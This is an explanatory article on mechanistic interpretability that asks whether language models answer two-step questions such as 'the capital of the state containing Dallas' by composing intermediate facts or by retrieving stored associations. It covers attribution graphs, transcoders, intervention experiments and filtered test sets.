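# Distinguishing retrieval from composition in language model circuits

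## Retrieval, composition and how circuits are read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It learns to answer factual questions, do sums and write verse by training on an enormous body of writing. Mechanistic interpretability is research into which computation inside the network produces a given answer. Researchers often ask whether the model reached an answer through intermediate steps or reproduced something from its training text.

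The usual example is an unfinished prompt: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024, adds "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model takes the same two steps or had memorized the ending from a similar sentence in training. Other groups have since studied the same question in models that anyone can download. *ADAG* (2026) examines Llama 3.1 8B, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a set of 100 such prompts about cities and capitals on Gemma-2-2B.

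Composition means computing an intermediate result and using it to produce an answer. Retrieval means producing an answer from an association that training stored as a unit, without computing the steps in between. The bridge entity is the unstated middle term of a two-step question, here Texas.

Retrieval and composition can produce the same output, and the difference matters only when someone changes the facts or the question. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston, an engineer edited that single fact in the model, and a user then asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model that composes would answer "Houston", while a model with a separately stored answer for Dallas would still answer "Austin". A model that composes could also answer for a small Texan town that no document mentions alongside the state capital, where a model that retrieves would have no stored answer.

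### How a transformer gets from text to answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a running total, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in, and layers pass information to each other only through it.

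In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, for example from "Dallas" to "is". An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

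So the model gets from "is" to "Austin" in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If it takes two steps, it has to represent Texas early enough for a later layer to look up the capital. Since every layer adds to the same running total, several independent contributions in favour of "Austin" can also add up.

The weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, come mostly from pretraining. Pretraining runs the model on web pages, books, code and other text, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. The model keeps no copy of this text to consult afterwards, so retrieval here means that the right input activates an association stored in the weights, not that the model searches through documents.

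Even the smallest models that Elhage and colleagues analysed can retrieve stored associations. A model with no layers reduces to $T = W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ turns the current token into a vector and $W_U$ turns that vector into scores for the next token. It can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Larger transformers also contain this direct path from input to output, which bypasses all the layers. A model with one layer of attention and no MLPs can also store patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B. "Dallas … is Austin" would fit that form, and no part of it corresponds to Texas.

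### Features, attribution graphs and interventions

Reading the mechanism out of a full-sized model is harder because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with more readable parts called features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognizable concept, such as Texas. Training penalizes the transcoder for deviating from the MLPs' output and for using many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, only a tiny fraction of which were active on any given token.

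Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for any single prompt by adding back the transcoder's error at each layer and holding the attention patterns at their values from the original run. This local replacement model reproduces the original only on that prompt. The same restriction applies in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the method on the downloadable Qwen-3 models. Tracing one prompt in these models takes between a few seconds and a minute or two.

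Inside the local replacement model, features affect one another by simple addition. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

the activity of $s$ multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the sum of all such contributions is the total input to $t$. A diagram of them for one prompt is an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph; their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and give up about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. A researcher then groups related features by hand under labels like "Texas" or "say a capital". A circuit is the set of components, with their connections, that produces the behaviour, and the pruned and labelled graph is the researcher's best sketch of it.

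The graph can be misleading. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, it shows what information moved to the last position but not why the model moved it. Anything the transcoder failed to capture goes into an error node, which has no incoming connections, so a chain of steps that passes through one can't be traced back any further. A local replacement can also produce the original model's output by a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes.

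The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervention, changing an internal activation in the original model and observing the effect on the output. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Four accounts of a correct answer

A correct "Austin" is compatible with at least four accounts of what went on inside the model, and they predict different things.

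The most literal form of retrieval is recalling a continuation verbatim. If the training text contained this sentence, or one very like it, and the model learned how it ends, the answer should depend on the wording. The model might well fail on a prompt such as "Dallas lies in a state whose seat of government is", and it should fail on any city for which no such sentence exists. The model would not use Texas as an intermediate step, so suppressing the Texas features should not change the answer.

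Retrieval can also work without a memorized sentence. Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so a direct association between the two names may be enough to produce the answer when the word "capital" is nearby. This association still works when the prompt is reworded, which makes it much harder to detect than a memorized sentence. It should strengthen with co-occurrence, the appearance of two names in the same document, and so be strong for Dallas and weak for a tiny town in the Texas Panhandle. It should also cause recognizable errors, with the model leaning towards the wrong capital when asked about a city that documents usually mention alongside the capital of a neighbouring state. As with a memorized sentence, the answer should stay the same when the model's representation of Texas is removed.

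On the compositional account, the model retrieves two facts separately and chains them. Dallas yields Texas, and Texas together with "capital" yields Austin. The model has to represent the bridge entity, Texas, before the answer, and the answer has to depend on that representation. A model that places Dallas in Oklahoma should therefore answer "Oklahoma City", and a model that cannot state one of the two facts when asked for it alone should usually fail at the combination.

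A model that composes some facts may not be able to compose others. It might chain facts about American cities because its training text contained many quiz questions about them, yet fail to chain facts that it only saw separately. The most ambitious account is that the model has a general procedure that works on new inputs. This account predicts a correct answer for an invented city in an invented state, provided the model has learned both facts separately. The Dallas example cannot settle whether this account is right, however well the circuit behaves, because neither the city nor the question is new to the model.

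Small models can move from one of these conditions to another during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts linking pairs of entities. The training set included every individual fact, but two-step combinations of only some of them. Early on, the model correctly answered almost all the two-step questions in the training set but did poorly on new ones, as it would if it had stored the answers. Much later, it reached perfect accuracy on new combinations of facts from the same group.

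To test whether the mechanism had also changed, researchers took the internal representation of a bridge entity from one context and inserted it into a question that reached the same entity by another path. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. The network later answered correctly more often after the insertion, and this success rate rose together with accuracy on the new combinations. The network therefore answered its training questions first by lookup and later through a reusable intermediate result, but its score on those questions did not reveal the change.

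But when the second step needed a fact that the model had seen only in isolation during training, accuracy stayed near chance however long training ran. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the different layers had learned. The lower layers could look up the fact from a word in the input, but the upper layers, where the second step has to happen, had learned only to pass a finished answer to the output. When the researchers made the two halves of the network share weights, the model generalized to those questions too, which supports their explanation.

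Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar boundary in ordinary English. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy, and for some of the people they added training sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. With the most effective mix of added text, GPT-2 Small correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the people in those sentences. For everyone else, it correctly answered only 1% of two-step questions, although it could still state 82% of the single facts.

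Even the 76% is doubtful evidence of composition. The added sentences already combined facts about the people in the test, so the model could have reached that score by recalling stored associations. Scores on three-step questions stayed at 1% for both groups. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations about particular people from the added text, not a reusable way of combining facts.

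These are small models trained on artificial data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports mixed results for larger models, which failed to combine two synthetic facts but could combine a synthetic fact with a natural one. The failures show that a model can hold both facts and still lack a procedure for combining them. They are not a fixed limit of transformers, since the strongest current models answer many two- and three-step questions without writing out any steps.

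### Why it is rarely one or the other

A model has to have stored the fact that Dallas is in Texas, because no rule derives the state from the city's name. It also has to have stored the capital of Texas, so each step of a composed answer may itself be retrieval. The answer as a whole is compositional because the output of the first lookup becomes the input of the second.

That connection may also be the only part we can understand from a circuit diagram. A Google DeepMind team reached this view after trying to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. The team narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, but could not fully explain how they worked.

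The researchers argue that in a pure memorization task, examples do not help with one another. Knowing LeBron James's team, for example, does not help predict Donovan Mitchell's. No general property of the input helps determine the answer, so an intermediate state has no such property to represent, and the best available explanation is the table of inputs and outputs itself. If that is right, a direct association between Dallas and Austin should look like a stretch of circuit with nothing readable in it. However, a real intermediate step that the transcoder missed would look much the same.

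Most facts about the world are less pure cases of memorization than this. The Google DeepMind team also describes memorization with rules of thumb, as with English plurals, where adding an "s" usually works and the exceptions must be memorized. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons instead of transcoder features. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This doesn't contradict the argument about pure lookup, which applies to random pairings that lack the related concepts ordinary facts have. But it does make sensible-looking features between question and answer poor evidence of composition, because even a one-step fact like "Dallas is in Texas" can have several of them.

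A model can use both kinds of route at once, as it does for Dallas. Alongside the path through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues found positive connections running straight from the Dallas features to "Austin". These connections form a direct route, which leads from the input to the answer without passing through the intermediate result. The researchers conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut, and they found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated. For instance, when the model names Michael Jordan's sport, one path leads from Jordan to basketball while another starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general.

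It is therefore often more useful to ask how much of an answer depends on retrieval and how much on composition than to label the circuit as one or the other. For "Austin", this means asking whether the model would still give that answer without the path through Texas, and whether that path would be enough without the shortcut.

### What the model computes and where it learned to

The distinction between retrieval and composition concerns how the model produces its answer, not which training text gave it the ability. These questions are easy to confuse because people use "memorized" for both. Someone who says the model memorized "Austin" may mean that the circuit runs straight from Dallas to the answer, or that the sentence appeared in the training text.

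The model may work through Texas even if the exact sentence was in its training text. Or it may have learned a direct association between the two cities without seeing that sentence, from thousands of pages that mention both. Compositional circuits are also learned from training text, so finding a relevant document doesn't prove retrieval.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formally distinguishes three things a researcher can score for one output $f(x)$: the parts of the input, the components of the model, and the examples in the training set. Circuit tracing mainly scores components. Training data attribution estimates how much particular documents contributed to the behaviour. Its methods include influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if one document had more or less weight during training.

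Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, draw the same distinction between what a circuit computes and what in the training text caused it to form, and their results give reason not to guess one from the other. They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B … A" the token B becomes more likely. Repetitive stretches of LaTeX and XML markup were among the training samples that most sped up the formation of these heads, a cause few people would guess from seeing a model repeat a character's surname in a story.

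### The order of the tests

The best place to start testing a claim of composition is the circuit, because the intermediate step has to be there. Tracing finds a candidate representation of Texas, and a successful intervention on it shows that it affects the answer. The intervention does not show whether the circuit works on new questions. Testing that requires questions that retrieval could not answer, built from invented facts or from combinations so unusual that no document is likely to have stated them. If the model succeeds, it did not rely on stored answers to those questions, but it may still have used a different procedure for the Dallas question.

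The next step is to search the training text for the output. A thorough search that finds nothing is evidence against verbatim retrieval, but only weak evidence against a direct association, which can form without a matching sentence. Outsiders cannot run this search for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its developer does not publish the training text. If a search finds a match, a test for memorization helps to rule out the possibility that the model would have produced the same words without having been trained on them.

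Estimates of which documents influenced the answer come last, partly because they rely on heavy approximation for large models. They can identify an influential document that a text search would miss because it shares no wording with the answer. They can also give a reason to discount a document that matches the answer but had little influence on it.

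## Tracing an intermediate step and intervening on it

Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This shows that the model can use a state to choose a capital, but not how much the original answer depended on Texas rather than on the direct route from Dallas to Austin.

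### The Dallas experiment

In the local replacement model for the Dallas prompt, the researchers worked backwards from "Austin" to the features that contributed to it. They labelled each feature by looking at the text that activated it and the output tokens it promoted. Some features represented part of the prompt, such as the word "capital". Others, mostly in later layers, pushed the model towards a particular output and had labels such as "say a capital" and "say Austin".

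Grouping these features takes judgement, since a feature is often more specific than the label on its group. For example, one feature in the Texas group responds to text about Texas law and government, a topic that has little to do with the feature's role here. The researchers fixed the groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

The simplified graph had two branches. In one, Dallas features activated Texas features. In the other, "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. Both branches promoted "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features and partly through direct connections to the output.

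To test this, the researchers suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

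These results suggest that the model works out which state is relevant separately from what kind of answer to give. They are less useful for distinguishing composition from retrieval, because the Dallas features feed both the route through Texas and the direct route. Suppressing them should change the answer whichever route matters more.

The drop in the Texas features is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers apply each change over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at precomputed values. Ameisen and colleagues explain that this almost forces a direct connection in the graph to appear in the experiment too, because both depend on the same weights. Effects further downstream, especially on the model's answer, are more informative.

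The swap tests the Texas step more directly. The researchers first traced a second prompt, which asked for the capital of the state containing Oakland. Its graph had the same structure, with California in place of Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They also replaced Texas with places that are not US states, which required stronger injections, perhaps because the new features fit less naturally into this circuit.

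Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model, has the same mixture of routes. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, while other paths led directly from Dallas to Austin.

### What a successful swap proves

A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the injected state, so the swap is good evidence that later layers can turn a representation of a state into its capital. Whether it also shows how much the model relies on this ability for the ordinary Dallas prompt depends on how strong the intervention was.

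Let $v$ be the support for "Austin" that passes through Texas, and $d$ the support from the direct route. We can ignore the "say a capital" features, since they promote Austin and Sacramento equally. We assume effects add up, and that California supports Sacramento as strongly as Texas supports Austin.

Before the intervention, Austin has support $v + d$ and Sacramento has none. If a researcher clamps Texas to $-m$ times its original value, Austin's support falls to $d - mv$. Injecting California at $k$ times its normal strength gives Sacramento $kv$. The answer therefore flips when

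$$kv > d - mv, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad (k + m)v > d.$$

If $v = 1$ and $d = 5$, five sixths of the original support for Austin is direct. With $m = 2$ and $k = 4$, Austin's support falls from 6 to 3 and Sacramento's rises from 0 to 4. The model then answers "Sacramento", even though removing Texas alone would have left most of Austin's support in place. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from Claude.

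A flip does put a lower limit on the share of the original support that passed through Texas:

$$\frac{v}{v + d} > \frac{1}{1 + k + m}.$$

| Texas clamped to | California injected at | Share through Texas if the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| zero | normal strength | more than 1/2 |
| −1 times its value | normal strength | more than 1/3 |
| −1 times its value | 2 times normal | more than 1/4 |
| −2 times its value | 4 times normal | more than 1/7 |

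So a swap at normal strength is much more informative than a stronger one. Researchers can also increase the strength gradually and record where the answer flips. Under the same assumptions, a flip at $k + m = 5$ would mean that one sixth of the support went through Texas.

A high threshold may also mean that the intervention captures only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues often had to clamp features to negative values, or inject them well above their typical activity, before the output changed meaningfully. They suspect that their interventions are incomplete in this way even when they have identified the mechanism correctly. This is plausible for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%.

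Suppose that the chosen features carry only a fraction $c$ of the model's representation of each state. The rest of the Texas representation continues to support Austin, and the condition becomes

$$(k + m)cv > d + (1 - c)v.$$

A model with no direct route ($d = 0$) whose features capture a sixth of the state representation would also flip its answer only when $k + m$ exceeds 5. The strength of the intervention alone can't distinguish this model from the one that gets five sixths of its support directly.

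To tell them apart, a researcher would also need to intervene on the direct route. If blocking the direct connections from Dallas to Austin doesn't change the answer while the Texas features stay at their natural strength, the path through Texas is sufficient. If removing the Texas features doesn't change the answer, that path isn't necessary, at least to the extent that those features capture Texas. Both could be true, since either route may be enough by itself.

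Effects also add up only approximately. The model rescales its activity between layers, so a large injection can make every other contribution negligible, including that of the direct route. The injection can also push the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. An answer of "Sacramento" would then show that the model has a usable path from state to capital, but not that this path contributes much to its answers on normal prompts.

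At a minimum, a report of a swap should state $m$ and $k$, define normal strength, and give both the result at normal strength and the smallest strength at which the answer flips. Changes in the scores of both answers are more useful than the final answer alone, because a drop from 6 to 3 doesn't change the final answer if "Austin" still scores highest.

The choice of layer also matters. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which is reasonable for finding a mechanism but tends to overstate how important it usually is. Readers also need to know how much of the support in the graph comes from the direct route, how much comes from unexplained error, and how many prompts the researchers tried. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts, so the Dallas result doesn't show how often the model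 composes.

### Do models compose on other tasks?

Researchers looked for hidden intermediate steps before attribution graphs existed. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts about, for example, the mother of a particular song's singer. They tested whether naming the song made the model represent the singer, and whether strengthening that representation made the answer more consistent with the information the model had stored about the singer. They found substantial evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second.

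Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional Reasoning in LLMs*, found that middle layers represent a set of possible intermediate answers rather than a single one, and that a corresponding set of final answers becomes active in the output. On this account, the model follows several paths in parallel. For Dallas, it might represent Texas strongly and Oklahoma weakly, and activate the capital of each to some degree. A swap that replaces only Texas would then leave the Oklahoma part of the intermediate step unchanged.

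Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked how often the intermediate answer appears. They assembled 18 two-step tasks, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish, finding the birth year of a film's director, and adding ten to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt gave ten inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input. The prompts usually didn't name the two steps, to avoid steering the model towards composition.

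Models often failed these tasks even when they could do each step separately. Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of such questions, depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its o4-mini, which could write out reasoning before it answered.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to study the successes. This method applies the model's final output step to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to rank every token in the vocabulary. If "authentic" ranks near the top while the model is turning "bogus" into "auténtico", the model has probably represented the English antonym as an intermediate step.

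They scored each example by the highest reciprocal rank that an intermediate answer reached in any layer, so first place scores 1, second 0.5 and tenth 0.1. They called processing compositional when an intermediate answer showed up clearly, and direct when they detected no sign of one.

For Llama 3 3B, the intermediate answer either reached the top two or never made the top ten in 82% of examples. Nearly every antonym-to-Spanish example looked compositional, while nearly every example about directors' birth years looked direct. Even adding 10 before doubling and adding 100 before doubling left different traces, although the arithmetic has the same structure.

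Visible composition correlated only weakly with accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$ across tasks), so a correct answer is weak evidence of which kind of processing produced it. The intermediate answer also appeared in many examples that the model got wrong.

The geometry of the model's embeddings, the vectors it uses for input and output tokens, was a better predictor. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed vector that could be added to any input's embedding to get close to the embedding of the correct answer. The better this worked, the less the model showed an intermediate answer, with $r^2 = 0.65$. The average $r^2$ across the other models they tested was similar. One explanation is that computing the intermediate step is mostly unnecessary when adding a single vector already connects inputs to answers. But this is a correlation across about a dozen tasks, and the researchers did not alter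 the geometry to see whether the mechanism changed.

### Reading a step and using it

The logit lens can find an intermediate answer that the model doesn't use. "Texas" might become readable just because the prompt mentions Dallas, while the model produces "Austin" by the direct route. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that a readable signal doesn't necessarily affect the output, so they also ran an intervention.

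The researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it found the German antonym of one word, at the point where the English antonym was easiest to read. They then inserted this activity while the model was finding the Spanish antonym of another word. If the model uses the English antonym as an intermediate step, it should now translate the first word's antonym into Spanish.

In examples that looked compositional, inserting the activity lowered the average score for the original answer by 0.95 and raised the score for the Spanish antonym of the other word by 0.20. The score for that word's German antonym rose by 0.24, so the inserted activity also carried some information about German. These results support a causal role for the intermediate answer, but the experiment did not isolate it cleanly. Effects were smaller on the tasks that asked for a company's headquarters or chief executive.

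The reverse error is to conclude that a model skipped a step because the lens did not detect it. The logit lens detects information only in the form the model uses to choose output tokens, and an earlier layer may represent a film's director in some other form. The lens also decodes one token at a time, so Khandelwal and Pavlick had to represent each name by its first token. For Martin Scorsese, that token may be only "Martin", which is a poor test of whether the model has identified him.

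The researchers repeated the analysis with another decoding method, the token identity patchscope, which inserts an internal vector into a second prompt that makes the model repeat tokens. The pattern was similar, but the relationship with embedding geometry weakened to $r^2 = 0.30$. The labels "compositional" and "direct" therefore depend partly on the decoding method. Until an intervention supports it, a "direct" label is best understood to mean that the method used found no intermediate answer.

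### Several steps folded into one

Even when a model truly skips the intermediate step, it may not have stored the answer during training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can combine many separate facts into an arrangement of vectors that lets it answer in one step.

The researchers trained transformers on artificial networks in which many separate paths lead out from a single starting node. The training data included every link between neighbouring nodes. For 75% of the paths, the models also learned the harder task of naming the first node after the start when given the last node. The researchers then tested the models on the remaining paths. No training example had paired those two nodes for these paths, so the models had no stored answer to retrieve.

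The models answered with as much as 100% accuracy on networks of up to 50,000 nodes, even though the researchers deliberately withheld feedback on the intermediate steps. This is surprising because one would expect the model to have to trace each path backwards, link by link, for up to ten links, which should be very hard to learn without that feedback.

The explanation lies in how the models stored the links. In the usual picture, which the researchers call associative memory, each node $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$ and a separate matrix $W$ records which nodes appeared together. The score for answering $v$ when given $u$ is

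$$\Phi(u)^T W\, \Phi(v),$$

which is high only for direct neighbours. In what they call geometric memory, the positions of the vectors carry the information, and the score is roughly

$$\Phi(u)^T \Phi(v).$$

Training moves nodes on the same path close together, including nodes that never appeared in the same example. The model can then find the first node by choosing the candidate closest to the last node, which replaces a chain of up to ten lookups with a single comparison.

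This arrangement emerged even when the researchers trained models only on individual links, not on whole paths. When they froze the vectors during training, the models failed at the path task.

Geometric memory doesn't fit either definition neatly. The combining happens during training, as the vectors are arranged, and the model doesn't compute the intermediate nodes when it answers. It also isn't retrieving an association that training stored as a unit, because the pair never appeared in training.

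Something similar could explain part of the direct route from Dallas to Austin. Separate facts about Texas might bring the two cities' vectors closer together even if few documents mention both, and the word "capital" could then make Austin a more likely answer than Houston. This is speculative because Noroozizadeh and colleagues have so far shown the effect only in symbolic tasks. But the possibility means that a correct answer to an unfamiliar combination, the subject of the next section, can rule out a stored answer without showing that the model computed an intermediate one.

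Attribution graphs may also be bad at recognizing this kind of memory. Training a transcoder encourages it to preserve information but not the geometry of the model's vectors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this geometry is lost when attribution graphs are used to study arithmetic addition. Other researchers have found numbers arranged in a helix, but the graphs show separate lookup features for different combinations of inputs. A graph that looks like a table of stored answers could therefore describe a model that uses geometry.

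### How a graph can hide or invent a step

The simplest reason a graph might miss Texas is that the transcoder has no good feature for it, which leaves that step in an error node. In one example graph from an 18-layer test model, only about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuit at all.

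A step can also be hidden in attention. Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph showed that the model chose "B" because a feature marking the right option was active there, but not how the model identified 1945 as right. The crucial step was determining where to attend, which the graph leaves out. The graph could miss a step in the same way on a two-step question whose facts appear in the prompt, if the model uses the first fact to find the second. The interventions on Claude also held attention patterns fixed, so they would not have revealed such a step.

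A more serious problem is that a transcoder can reproduce the model's activity through a different mechanism. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread note that having to match the model after every layer limits how far a transcoder can do this. But they constructed a simple example in which it does, using the absolute value function and repeated training data.

For two-step questions, the most worrying mismatch is when a transcoder skips an intermediate step that the model uses. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to every later layer. Training penalizes active features, so the transcoder can reduce the penalty by having a Dallas feature supply Austin-related output directly instead of activating a separate Texas feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this effect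 in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced deep, multi-step circuits with sums of shallow, single-step ones that still matched the model's behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a possible case in a real model. On a prompt that asked for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this back-and-forth. On another prompt about capitals, its average path length was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for a graph that used a separate transcoder for each layer.

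The direct route from Dallas to Austin could therefore be partly an artefact of the method. If so, the measured share of the direct route is too high, and Claude is more compositional than the graph suggests. The shortcut in Gemma-2-2B is evidence that the method isn't the whole explanation, if that graph was made with per-layer transcoders, which the first public tools for the model used. Repeating the Dallas graph with both kinds of transcoder would help test this.

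Interventions in the original model help, but they test the graph only coarsely. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. But when they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew with each layer after that. A claim about composition depends on these longer-range effects, because the features for Dallas have to affect those for Texas, which then have to affect the answer, Austin.

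Some features may also reflect the original model less closely than others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many of the active features in late layers closely matched individual neurons in the original model. These features tended to reappear in transcoders trained from a different random start, and they responded to small changes in the input much as the original MLP did. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not respond as the MLP did.

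The remaining features can still be informative, since they often represent recognizable concepts, and transcoders are much better than neurons at picking out specific two-word phrases. But a readable label such as "Texas" is not evidence that the model itself has a corresponding part. Features that match neurons are also rare in early layers, where a model may well have to identify the state to look up the capital later.

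*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested the methods on a purpose-built model whose true features were known, and gave the methods enough capacity to represent those features exactly. In every configuration, transcoders did better than sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from that output alone. Even in this favourable setting, the autoencoders recovered the true features poorly, with average cosine similarities between 0.37 and 0.47.

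Researchers can check a proposed Texas step by training a second transcoder or by building the graph from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a small set of the most active neurons, with a simple learned correction, reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. If Texas appears in both kinds of graph, and changing it at normal strength changes the original model's answer, the step is unlikely to be an artefact of one transcoder.

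## Testing with questions whose answers were not in the training text

Swapping Texas for California shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can get from a state to its capital, but some training document may already have answered the Dallas question. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking questions that no document is likely to have answered. They either start from real facts and discard every question that offers a shortcut, or make up facts and teach them to the model. Researchers who use real facts can't be completely sure what the model saw in training. Invented facts remove that doubt, but models seem to store them in a way that makes them harder to combine.

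### Two shortcuts

A test question might be "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A model that composes would recall first that Johansson was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the 1984 Games. Johansson is the subject of the question, 1984 is the bridge entity, and the United States is the answer, or object.

A model could also reach the answer through a subject-object association. Johansson is American, so many documents mention both her and the United States, and the model may connect the two without using 1984 or the Olympics. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is probably such an association.

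A relation-object association doesn't involve Johansson. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is a good guess whatever year the question is about.

Replacing Johansson with the British singer Adele, who was born in 1988, separates these possibilities. A model that composes should answer "South Korea". One that relies on the subject would tend to answer "United Kingdom", and one that guesses from the relation would still answer "United States".

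### Filtering real facts

Yang's group, which had earlier tested models on questions about the mother of a song's singer, built a test set called SOCRATES in 2024 to exclude both shortcuts. The group first selected kinds of facts where the subject and the answer were unlikely to appear together and the answer was hard to guess from the rest of the question. Because developers rarely publish their training text, the group searched a collection of 4.8 billion documents instead and removed questions whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. It then checked the remaining pairs with web searches, leaving 7,232 questions.

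The group found that 85% of an earlier set of two-step questions could be answered using shortcuts, so a high score on that set would have been weak evidence of composition.

On SOCRATES, when the best models of 2024 knew both single facts, they correctly answered about 80% of the questions where the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of those where it was a year. An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference and depended mostly on how many questions of each type the set contained.

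The gap may reflect how people write about countries and years. Many sentences are about a country's capital, currency or national anthem, so a model gets a lot of training in retrieving facts about countries. A year is more often a detail in a sentence about something else. Countries are also easier to infer, since a Japanese-sounding name makes Japan likely even without other information about the person. If the model then used Japan to find the answer, that would still be composition, but the first step would be a guess based on the name.

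### What filtering costs

Removing every pair that appears together also removes most well-known names. Suppose that $n_s$ documents mention the subject, $n_o$ mention the answer, and the collection contains $N$ documents. If the names were scattered independently, the expected number of documents containing both would be

$$E = \frac{n_s n_o}{N}.$$

A subject that appears in 10,000 of the 4.8 billion documents and an answer that appears in 5 million would appear together in about 10 documents by chance. The probability that they never appear together is roughly $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the expected number of shared documents, or 3 in 100,000.

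| Documents that mention the subject | Expected joint documents | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 104 | practically zero |

These illustrative figures are optimistic, because names in the same chain of facts usually appear together more often than chance would predict. The remaining questions therefore tend to involve obscure names and unusual relations.

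Such facts may be harder for a model to combine, even if it can state each one when asked. A low score on filtered questions could therefore underestimate how often the model composes familiar facts. A high score is more informative because the model succeeded on a difficult selection of questions.

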